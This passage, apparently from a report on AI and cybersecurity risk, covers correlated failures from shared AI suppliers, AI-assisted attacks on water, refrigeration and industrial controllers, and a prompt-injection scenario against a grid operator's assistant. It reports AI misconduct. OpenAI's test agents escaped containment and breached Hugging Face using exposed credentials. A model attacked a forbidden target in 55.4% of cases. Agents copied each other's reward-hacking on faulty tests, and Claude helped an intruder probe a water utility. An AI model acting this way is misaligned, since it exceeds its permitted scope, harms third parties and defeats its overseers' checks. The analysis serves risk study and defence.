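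The breach also affected other organisations. The models used credentials that were already public to access four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Leaving credentials exposed is an old kind of carelessness, and a human intruder could have used them just as easily. But the agents were faster. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Carrier Management, the breach took hours, where a person would probably have needed weeks.

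AI also helped Hugging Face respond. Its staff used language models to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it from the logs in hours instead of the usual days. The safeguards on the commercial models they tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. A month earlier, according to Axios, an internal team had seen agents go online without permission. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company said in an August technical report that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued a goal in ways their developer did not want) as a failure of security.

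OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed the safeguards that would normally stop them, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an office assistant would break into another company. It is much better evidence that a restricted environment can fail to contain an agent, even at a company that builds such agents and has staff watching them. Much of the clean-up fell to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but victims have to replace their credentials even when a break-in isn't malicious.

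OpenAI later tested for the same behaviour by taking the hardest problems from the original hacking test and planting a second, forbidden target in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, because the test covers only two planted targets in one kind of task.

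## Many organisations relying on the same models and suppliers

A hidden instruction that works on one company's AI agent may also work at every other company whose agent uses the same model. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many systems fail together from the same cause. It can affect even organisations that have maintained their own systems well.

### The arithmetic of failing together

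Suppose a thousand organisations each face a 1% chance of a serious computer failure in a given year. If the causes are independent, 10 fail in an average year, and the number stays between 4 and 16 in about 19 years out of 20. Now suppose all thousand depend on one supplier, which has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that stops every customer. The average is still 10 a year, but in 99 years out of 100 none fail, and in the other year all 1,000 do.

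Real cases mostly fall between these two. Let n be the number of organisations, p the chance that each fails, and ρ the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a year's total typically falls from the average, is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For the thousand organisations, this gives:

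| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between organisations is too small to notice by comparing the records of any two. Across a thousand organisations, though, it more than triples the spread of the total, because it adds up over almost half a million pairs.

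Simultaneous failures can also raise the average harm if repair capacity is limited. Suppose repair crews can restore 20 organisations a day. If ten organisations fail at separate times each year, each loses about a day, for a total of 10 lost days a year. If 1,000 fail at once, repairs take 50 days and the average organisation waits 25 days, for a total of 25,000 lost days. If this happens once a century, there are still ten failures a year on average, but 250 lost days a year, 25 times as many.

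### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best-known example came from ordinary software. Part of CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows and loads early when a computer starts. The company regularly sends Falcon small files describing new methods of attack, so that it can look for them without a full upgrade.

According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a type of check with 21 fields in February 2024, but the code that ran the check supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because the tests and the early files all had a "match anything" entry in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new file required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's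 checking tool had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

The CrowdStrike file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but the others took longer to recover. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online.

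CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that later crashed, and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### What AI users share

AI adds to what organisations have in common. Many use the same few model providers, and those providers may rent computers from the same cloud companies. Customers of different providers may still run the same agent software and share its flaws. Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes.

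Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen call dependence on common providers "concentration risk" and the tendency of separate systems to make similar errors "correlation risk". Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that their study drew on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The study identifies possible dangers but does not measure losses. According to the study, a company may not know about its shared dependencies. For example, a bank could buy a customer-service assistant from one firm and a fraud detector from another without learning that both use the same model.

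The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, suits this problem well. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which is also the chance that two randomly chosen customers have the same supplier. If four providers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Suppose the thousand organisations are split among these providers in those proportions, and each provider independently has a 1% chance of failing. The average number of organisations affected is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 54, more than half of what it would be with a single supplier. If all four providers rent the same data centre, the index does not measure the most important risk, which is that a failure there would stop every organisation.

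Figures on AI use are easier to find than figures on who supplies it. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* cites an official survey, announced in October 2026, in which 86% of UK financial firms reported using AI. It adds that about half of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. Neither figure shows how many of these organisations would stop operating if one provider did. The European Central Bank warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the bank's finding that firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks.

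Concentration can arise even when every customer chooses sensibly. If one model fails 1% of the time and its nearest rival 2%, each firm has good reason to pick the first, but then they all fail at the same time. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also describes research on "model multiplicity", which finds that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. For some tasks, organisations could therefore use different models without losing accuracy.

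### Outages at AI providers

On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services failed at overlapping times. Anthropic's Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and SpaceXAI's Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex followed at 14:43. A customer who used ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have lost both.

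Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, Anthropic on an unspecified infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently depend on that centre, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. A connection between the Claude and Grok outages is more plausible than one with OpenAI's, because Claude and Grok failed within seven minutes of each other.

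Outages can also overlap by chance when they are frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints from American users. Four AI services had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so an outage at any other provider had a 43% chance (39 days out of 90) of falling on a day when Claude was also disrupted, even with no shared cause. Three services failing within the same two hours is much less likely, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual.

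Ookla's figures probably exaggerate how much reliability worsened. Ookla compared each day with the service's median for the whole period, so a service whose audience grew quickly would exceed the threshold more easily in 2026 than in 2025, even if it failed equally often in both years.

A backup provider helps much less if even a small part of its downtime has the same cause as the main provider's. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that stops both, they are down together for about nine and a half hours.

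A backup model from the same provider may fail at the same time as the main one. On 23 November, Anthropic reported errors on requests to five named models "and other Claude models" at once, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). A company that planned to fall back on a smaller Claude model would probably have had trouble with it too.

### Models that make the same mistakes

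An error that several models share is harder to notice than an outage, because the models keep running. This is particularly true if a company uses one of those models to check another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Looking only at errors matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. In the first set, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, which had more answers to choose from, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

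Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying design, agreed more often. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for the models' developers and designs. Greater capability could therefore improve each product while making errors across products less independent. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the tests. The few questions that strong models are marked wrong on probably include some where the official answer is mistaken and the models agree because they are right.

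Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. This measure makes the models look more alike than they are, because an unexpected outcome pushes all their errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

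*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their results were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each gets 60% of the rest right, the figure rises to 76% without either model copying the other.

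The objection matters for explaining why models agree, but much less for a company that relies on them. If the main system and its backup fail on the same problem, the company is unprotected whether the cause was shared training data or the difficulty of the problem. Suppose an AI model writes a security flaw into 10% of its programs and a second model reviews them. If the reviewer misses one flaw in ten at random, 1% of all programs will still be flawed after review. If it instead misses 60% of the flaws that the first model tends to write, the figure is 6%. Kim and colleagues did not test code, so the 60% here is only an illustration, but the widespread failure to prevent log injection suggests that models do share weaknesses of this kind.

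### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also come to behave alike by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report that the task was impossible. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

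When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced the copying but did not end it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The example may have influenced agents partly by suggesting that cheating was allowed and partly by showing them a method that passed the test.

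Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing which work had been accepted. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, or about 57 agents, three rounds after it began to spread. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached 12%.

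The gap between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that cheating spreads, because after the first round Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. An agent and its neighbours could have cheated for the same reason, such as seeing honest programs fail. The smaller experiments are better evidence of cause, because they changed only what appeared in the record.

These results are a poor guide to how often deployed agents cheat. Every task was a programming problem with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the agents in the networks ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in its part of the study, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to later problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to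 cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The experiments give developers a reason to test agents in groups. A company that found that single agents cheated 7% of the time, and assumed that agents don't influence each other, would expect about 18 agents in a team of 256 to cheat. The actual number could be far lower or higher, depending on what the first few agents wrote in the record. If agents share a code repository and one switches off an inconvenient security check, the others might copy that too, though the experiments did not test this.

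### The advantages of a large supplier

Sharing a supplier also has benefits, which can be large for security. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can repair it once for every customer, with nothing for them to install, while owners who have to install repairs themselves often take weeks. In the Claude outage of 23 November, Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, and service was normal an hour later.

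Large suppliers can afford specialists that a local hospital cannot, and they see attacks across many customers. For example, in 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose victims might not have recognised their separate break-ins as one operation. But a break-in at a supplier may expose every customer, which gives attackers more reason to attack it.

Whether a shared supplier reduces total harm depends heavily on how quickly it can restore service. Suppose a thousand organisations would each have a 3% chance of failure per year if they ran their own systems, while a good supplier has a 0.5% chance per year of a failure that stops them all. If each failure lasts a day, the organisations running their own systems lose a total of about 30 days a year. With the supplier, they lose an average of 5 days a year in total if it can restore everyone within a day, but 125 if crews have to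 visit the organisations and can restore only 20 a day. The Claude outage resembled the one-day recovery, and the CrowdStrike outage was closer to the slower one.

Governments have begun to treat the largest suppliers as a shared risk. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* notes that British regulators can directly oversee technology companies whose failure could affect several financial firms, and that an EU law sets rules for banks' use of outside suppliers. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, goes further and proposes using antitrust law and interoperability requirements to reduce dependence on a few cloud companies. Interoperability would help customers switch when a supplier fails, but it would do little about models that make the same mistakes.

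CrowdStrike kept its central update system but slowed it down by sending each new file to a small group of machines first. Customers can also now decide when and where to install it. This limits the damage from a bad file, but customers who delay an update go without protection against the newest attacks until they install it.

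## Power, water and other critical infrastructure

Some of the equipment that runs power grids and waterworks goes months or years without repair, and attackers who break into it can flood a building or cut off a town's water. Attackers did damage of this kind in 2026. However, the attacks with the strongest evidence of AI use had no known physical effects, and AI's role in the damaging attacks is uncertain.

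### Operational technology and its repair

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, do much of this work. Many times a second, they read sensors and apply a set of rules that determine whether machinery should be on or off. A controller at a water tower might start a pump when the level falls below three metres and stop it at eight. An attacker can make the tower overflow by raising the upper limit to twelve metres, and can hide the overflow by also changing the reading on the operator's screen.

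Industrial controllers are harder to patch than office laptops because patching one often means stopping the process it runs, and some plants stop for maintenance only once a year. Engineers also need to test the new version away from the live plant and check that it works with equipment from other manufacturers. Many operators lack the staff and money for this, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), and testing can itself interrupt the service. Some industrial equipment reacts badly to any unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack can cause a stoppage. Replacing old equipment is also risky, as the FAA found in November when installing a router led to a nationwide halt in takeoffs.

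Owners keep controllers for decades. Siemens released its S7-300 series in the 1990s, and attackers were still looking for those controllers in August 2026. Engineers of that period expected control networks to stay isolated, so they saw little need for controllers to check who was sending commands. Modbus, a widely used protocol from 1979, has no such check in its original form. Owners later connected many of these networks to office systems or the internet so that staff and contractors could work remotely.

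Some owners do not know that their controllers are exposed, particularly if a contractor set up the connection. According to Newman's essay for the Center for AI Safety, from about 2024, CISA often needed subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable infrastructure. Most of the problems the agency detected remained a year later.

Faster exploit writing may matter less to a plant than to an office. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to build an exploit from 30 days to one. An office that patches after 15 days goes from no exposure to 14 days of it. A plant that patches after 180 days was already exposed for 150 of them, and that rises to 179. AI can do the plant more harm by increasing the number of attackers who understand its equipment.

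### Attacks on control systems

The evidence about AI is very uneven across the main cases of 2026:

| Target | Evidence that attackers used AI | Known physical effects |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (January) | Investigators recovered the AI-written tools | None |
| Water systems in several US states (July) | Not established | Lost pressure, flooding, a plant offline |
| Siemens controllers in the US (August warning) | Five US agencies identified AI-generated scripts | None reported |
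| Refrigeration in Europe (October and November) | Suspected, not established | Fires, damaged equipment, spoiled food |

#### Monterrey

The attacker who used AI tools against Mexican government agencies also broke into the office network of Monterrey's water utility. The utility serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

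According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the control system and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. The server's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others based on information about the victim, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control system.

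AI mainly helped by identifying the server and explaining its importance within hours of the break-in. The techniques were already public. Dragos concluded that current models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems, and reported that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

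#### Siemens controllers

In August, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in factories, energy companies, waterworks and other sites (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). According to the report, the attackers use commercial scanning services to find poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet. Their scripts include a free library for communicating with Siemens equipment and pose as ordinary monitoring tools. Once connected, they can read or change a controller's memory and program.

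The agencies believe the attackers are studying particular sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They list possible effects, including interference with emergency shutdown systems, but report no damage. They do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. A programmer who knew the equipment could have written similar scripts with the same library, so the agencies' main concern is that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time required.

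#### American water systems

The water attacks of 26 and 27 July involved a different make of controller, Rockwell Automation's. The attackers changed network addresses and passwords on controllers that owners had left accessible from the internet, according to Avertium's *coordinated attack on rockwell micrologix plcs disrupts water systems across 7 states*. They disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Some officials suspected Iran.

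The worst damage was in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, where the treatment plant and well went offline until crews restored them by hand, according to TechRadar. CPO Magazine reports flooding and lost pressure at some utilities but no risk of contamination. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that such attacks led to boil-water notices. Utilities commonly issue these as a precaution when pressure falls, because dirty water can then seep into the pipes.

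Attackers did not need AI to do this. In 2023, Iranian-linked hackers got into controllers at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and one expert called such devices "very low-hanging fruit". But AI may have had some part in the recent attacks. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026), citing a report by Startup Fortune, states that Dragos examined malware used against a water utility and thought AI had probably helped to write it. The account does not name the utility, so the malware may have come from a separate attack.

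#### Refrigeration in Europe

On 11 and 12 October, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops. Defrosting warms a refrigerator's coils to melt ice, so too much of it spoils the food. The attack caused fires, damaged equipment and destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) describes a second wave in early November that reached retailers in at least seven more countries. Someone also tampered with cold-storage equipment at three facilities of the French blood service. France attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

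The security firm Recorded Future tracks an Iranian hacking group that probably belongs to this unit. It found that the group had apparently set up software for using several AI models through one interface. It also saw servers probably linked to the group communicating with servers hosting Claude. But Recorded Future has not connected those servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played a part in them (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment.

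Claroty, another industrial security company, showed that AI could have helped. It used about $6 worth of AI to reproduce, in 28 minutes, six months of manual research on the brand of refrigeration equipment involved. Reproducing the research was easier than doing it for the first time because Claroty already knew what it should find, but at that price an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

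These attacks did more damage than earlier ones typically did. In a March review, Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the Russian company Kaspersky's industrial security team, discussed attacks on water, food and energy sites through remote-desktop connections left open to the internet. The most common result was a temporary loss of remote control. The war between Iran and the United States gave Iranian hackers a stronger motive, so the increase in damage does not show that AI was responsible. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks geopolitics has contributed more than AI to the rise in industrial hacking.

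### AI inside the control room

Operators can also create a risk by installing AI themselves. An AI assistant can sort alarms, summarise incidents and help plan maintenance, which is useful where experienced staff are scarce. But staff may make decisions about physical equipment based on a wrong answer from the assistant.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, divide the risks of AI in infrastructure into five parts:

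- **New capability** covers what AI enables attackers and defenders to do.
- **Entry routes** are the ways an attacker can corrupt an AI system or obtain data through it, including its training data, suppliers and reference documents. They also include staff pasting confidential material into public chatbots.
- **Spread between systems** happens when one error reaches others through shared models, data or automated decisions.
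- **Loss of control** means that staff remain formally in charge but cannot understand or stop what is happening in time.
- **Capacity to respond** is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover.

#### The electricity-grid example

Thapa and colleagues show how the parts can combine in a hypothetical electricity grid:

1. A company that runs high-voltage lines installs an AI assistant from an outside vendor. The assistant looks up answers in engineering manuals, incident records, notes on the grid's layout and the vendor's advisories.
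2. An attacker, perhaps with AI's help, alters one of these sources or an update to the model. The attacker does not need to break into the control system. If the altered text contains hidden instructions, this is a prompt injection, but a false technical detail could be enough.
3. While the grid is under strain, the assistant uses the altered material and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action.
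4. The operator has many alarms to deal with and little time. The recommendation looks like normal procedure, so the operator accepts it.
5. The action changes protection settings or the assumptions used to direct power, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems.
6. Other tools reuse the same false information. Staff take longer to find the cause, and it is unclear whether the operator or the vendor should deal with the assistant.

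If two parallel power lines each carry 60% of their safe limit and an operator switches one off, the other has to carry about 120%. Its protective equipment then disconnects it to prevent damage, and the power has to flow through a third route. A single bad recommendation can therefore disable more equipment than the operator switched off.

The steps involve all five parts. The attacker's use of AI is a new capability, the altered document is an entry route, and the operator's misplaced trust is a loss of control. The overloads and reused information spread the problem. Confusion over responsibility delays the response.

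Requiring human approval would not prevent this failure, because the operator does approve the action. A check that does not depend on the assistant's documents would help more, such as a program that calculates the load on each line before a switch opens. It would show the 120% load and could block the action. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's permissions and connections, and making its changes reversible.

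They also argue that operators should measure the time from the start of a failure to its containment, not just how well software detects it. Suppose detection takes ten minutes, and checking the alert, getting approval and acting on it take another 45. An AI detector that takes one minute would cut the total from 55 minutes to 46, which may still be too slow if the failure spreads in 20.

#### How strong the evidence is

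The review is qualitative, so it does not estimate how likely the grid failure is. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources, kept 226 and sorted them by the kinds of risk they discussed. A source could count under several headings. The counts measure how many sources discussed a risk, not how often it occurred. New capability had 157 sources, while spread between systems had only 23. The reviewers describe the evidence on spread as comparatively sparse because such failures are difficult to observe.

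Their search ended in January 2026, before most of this year's attacks became public. Those attacks provide better evidence about attackers' use of AI, but add little about AI failures in control rooms. Each step in the grid example resembles a known problem with automation or language models, so the danger is plausible, but much less is known about how often all the steps would occur together. A false paper manual could also mislead an operator, but an AI assistant makes the problem worse if staff trust its answer more than the manual, or if many operators use the same corrupted source.

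### What has limited physical attacks

Attackers have needed skill, access, knowledge of the site and a willingness to cause damage. AI reduces some of these requirements much more than others.

#### Skill

AI has most clearly reduced the skill that attackers need. In Monterrey, it supplied industrial knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models in 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan for attacking industrial systems. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time.

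Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Three models that it considered among the most capable succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, so general capability did not reliably predict the results. Frenos also used a fairly simple setup, and better tools might have raised the scores. On the other hand, a plan may fail when carried out, and Frenos gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to obtain.

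The skill required also depends on the attacker's aim. One command may stop a pump, but destroying it while its safety systems are working requires understanding how the whole process will respond. Thapa and colleagues conclude that AI makes it easier to apply techniques for attacking office networks to industrial equipment, but that attackers still need to understand the process and its safety limits.

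#### Access

AI does less to reduce attackers' need for access. Scanning services could already list exposed controllers, and the attackers in July needed no elaborate route to them. AI can help an intruder find a path from an office network to the controls, as it did in Monterrey, but the last step there failed because the intruder could not get past the password. Owners can also make access harder without waiting for a patch, by taking controllers off the internet. An outsider must then find another way in, however capable their AI model is.

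#### Knowledge of the site

An attacker can learn much of what they need to know about a site from a controller's program. *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found Iranian-linked hackers had copied project files from exposed controllers, rewritten control programs and falsified the values that operators saw. The project files can show which pump a command starts and what conditions stop it. An AI model could help an attacker interpret them, though it might still lack facts that nobody wrote down, such as which valve staff always adjust by hand.

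Attackers need less local knowledge when many sites use the same equipment in the same way. In France they could repeat similar changes across hundreds of shops. Power stations differ more, so an attacker may have to study each one.

#### Restraint

Newman's "cyberattack overhang" depends on the restraint of capable states. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that gained access to American infrastructure in order to disrupt it later. Such access does not lead to damage until a government decides to use it.

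Iran's restraint seems to have weakened because of the war. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran generally seems to want psychological effects more than outright destruction. If so, Iran is still showing some restraint, and the modest damage to American water systems doesn't reliably show what its hackers could do.

Even if governments hold back, AI could help less restrained groups attack infrastructure. Suppose ten groups can disrupt a power grid but only one is willing to, while 500 others are willing but don't know how. If AI gives the skill to one in fifty of those 500, the number of groups both able and willing rises from one to eleven. The Monterrey case shows how this might begin. Investigators still do not know who the attacker was, and the attacker had no apparent plan to target a water system until an AI model identified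 one.

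## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Repairs are permanent, which gives defenders an advantage that attackers cannot match. A flaw that a company removes from its code stays out of every later copy, while an exploit stops working once the victim installs the patch. The company can also search for flaws before release, when attackers have no copy of the program and customers don't have to install a patch. It has the source code and employees who know what the code is supposed to do. If AI makes searching easy, companies could find most flaws before anyone else does. This is the best reason to expect more capable models to reduce harm in the long run.

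Attackers have an advantage because they need only one remaining flaw, so a company that closes 99 of 100 ways into its product is still vulnerable. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the upper hand across the internet as a whole for decades, while research from Aspen Digital suggests that defenders may now be gaining momentum, especially in software security. Neither source establishes what will happen when both sides become much better at finding flaws.

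### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* how the odds change when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one example, a country builds a wall along its border. An invader can walk around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

They apply similar reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough to find D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

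zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

For a program with 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Attacker's zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 300 | 70% | 210 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 700 | 30% | 210 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

If a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker and a defender each independently find 100 of them, the attacker will have about 90 zero-days, or flaws the defender has not found. If AI raised both sides to 500 flaws, the attacker would have about 250 zero-days. If it raised both to 900, the number would fall back to about 90. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern, in which growing investment favours attack at first and defence later, in several kinds of conflict.

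The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that programmers add no new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing these assumptions does not seem to change the basic pattern. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might make this more common. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run they expected it to favour defence, provided defenders could find a large majority of the flaws and do so faster than new ones appeared.

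In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it, which is a much bigger simplification. When each side finds 900 of the 1,000 flaws, they have 810 in common, so an owner who installs every patch faces only the attacker's 90 zero-days, while an owner who installs none faces all 900 flaws the attacker found. More searching by both sides can therefore make well-kept systems safer and neglected ones more vulnerable.

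### Whether flaws run out

A single repair helps less when a program has more flaws. Suppose an attacker secretly knows 10 flaws in a program that has 20. A defender who finds and fixes one at random has a 50% chance of fixing one the attacker knows. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the chance is 0.1%, and the defender would have to fix about 1,000 flaws to eliminate one the attacker knows.

Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that real software is more like the second program, so searching for flaws does little to disarm attackers. Older estimates support this view. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a private stockpile of zero-days within a year. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which attackers and defenders had 9% of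 bugs in common in young software and 0.8% in mature software.

AI has probably increased the overlap, because many people now run similar models on the same code. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable, with "enormous duplication" among them (GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026)). The duplicates burden maintainers, but they also suggest that each repair is worth more than the older figures imply. If honest searchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with the same tools would probably find many of them too.

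#### A test on Windows

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the findings of different models overlap. Seven models searched the December 2025 versions of twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had only the compiled programs and no hint of where to look. Each could write up to 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) per component. A flaw counted only if it crashed a fresh copy of Windows and an AI judge agreed with the model's explanation of the crash.

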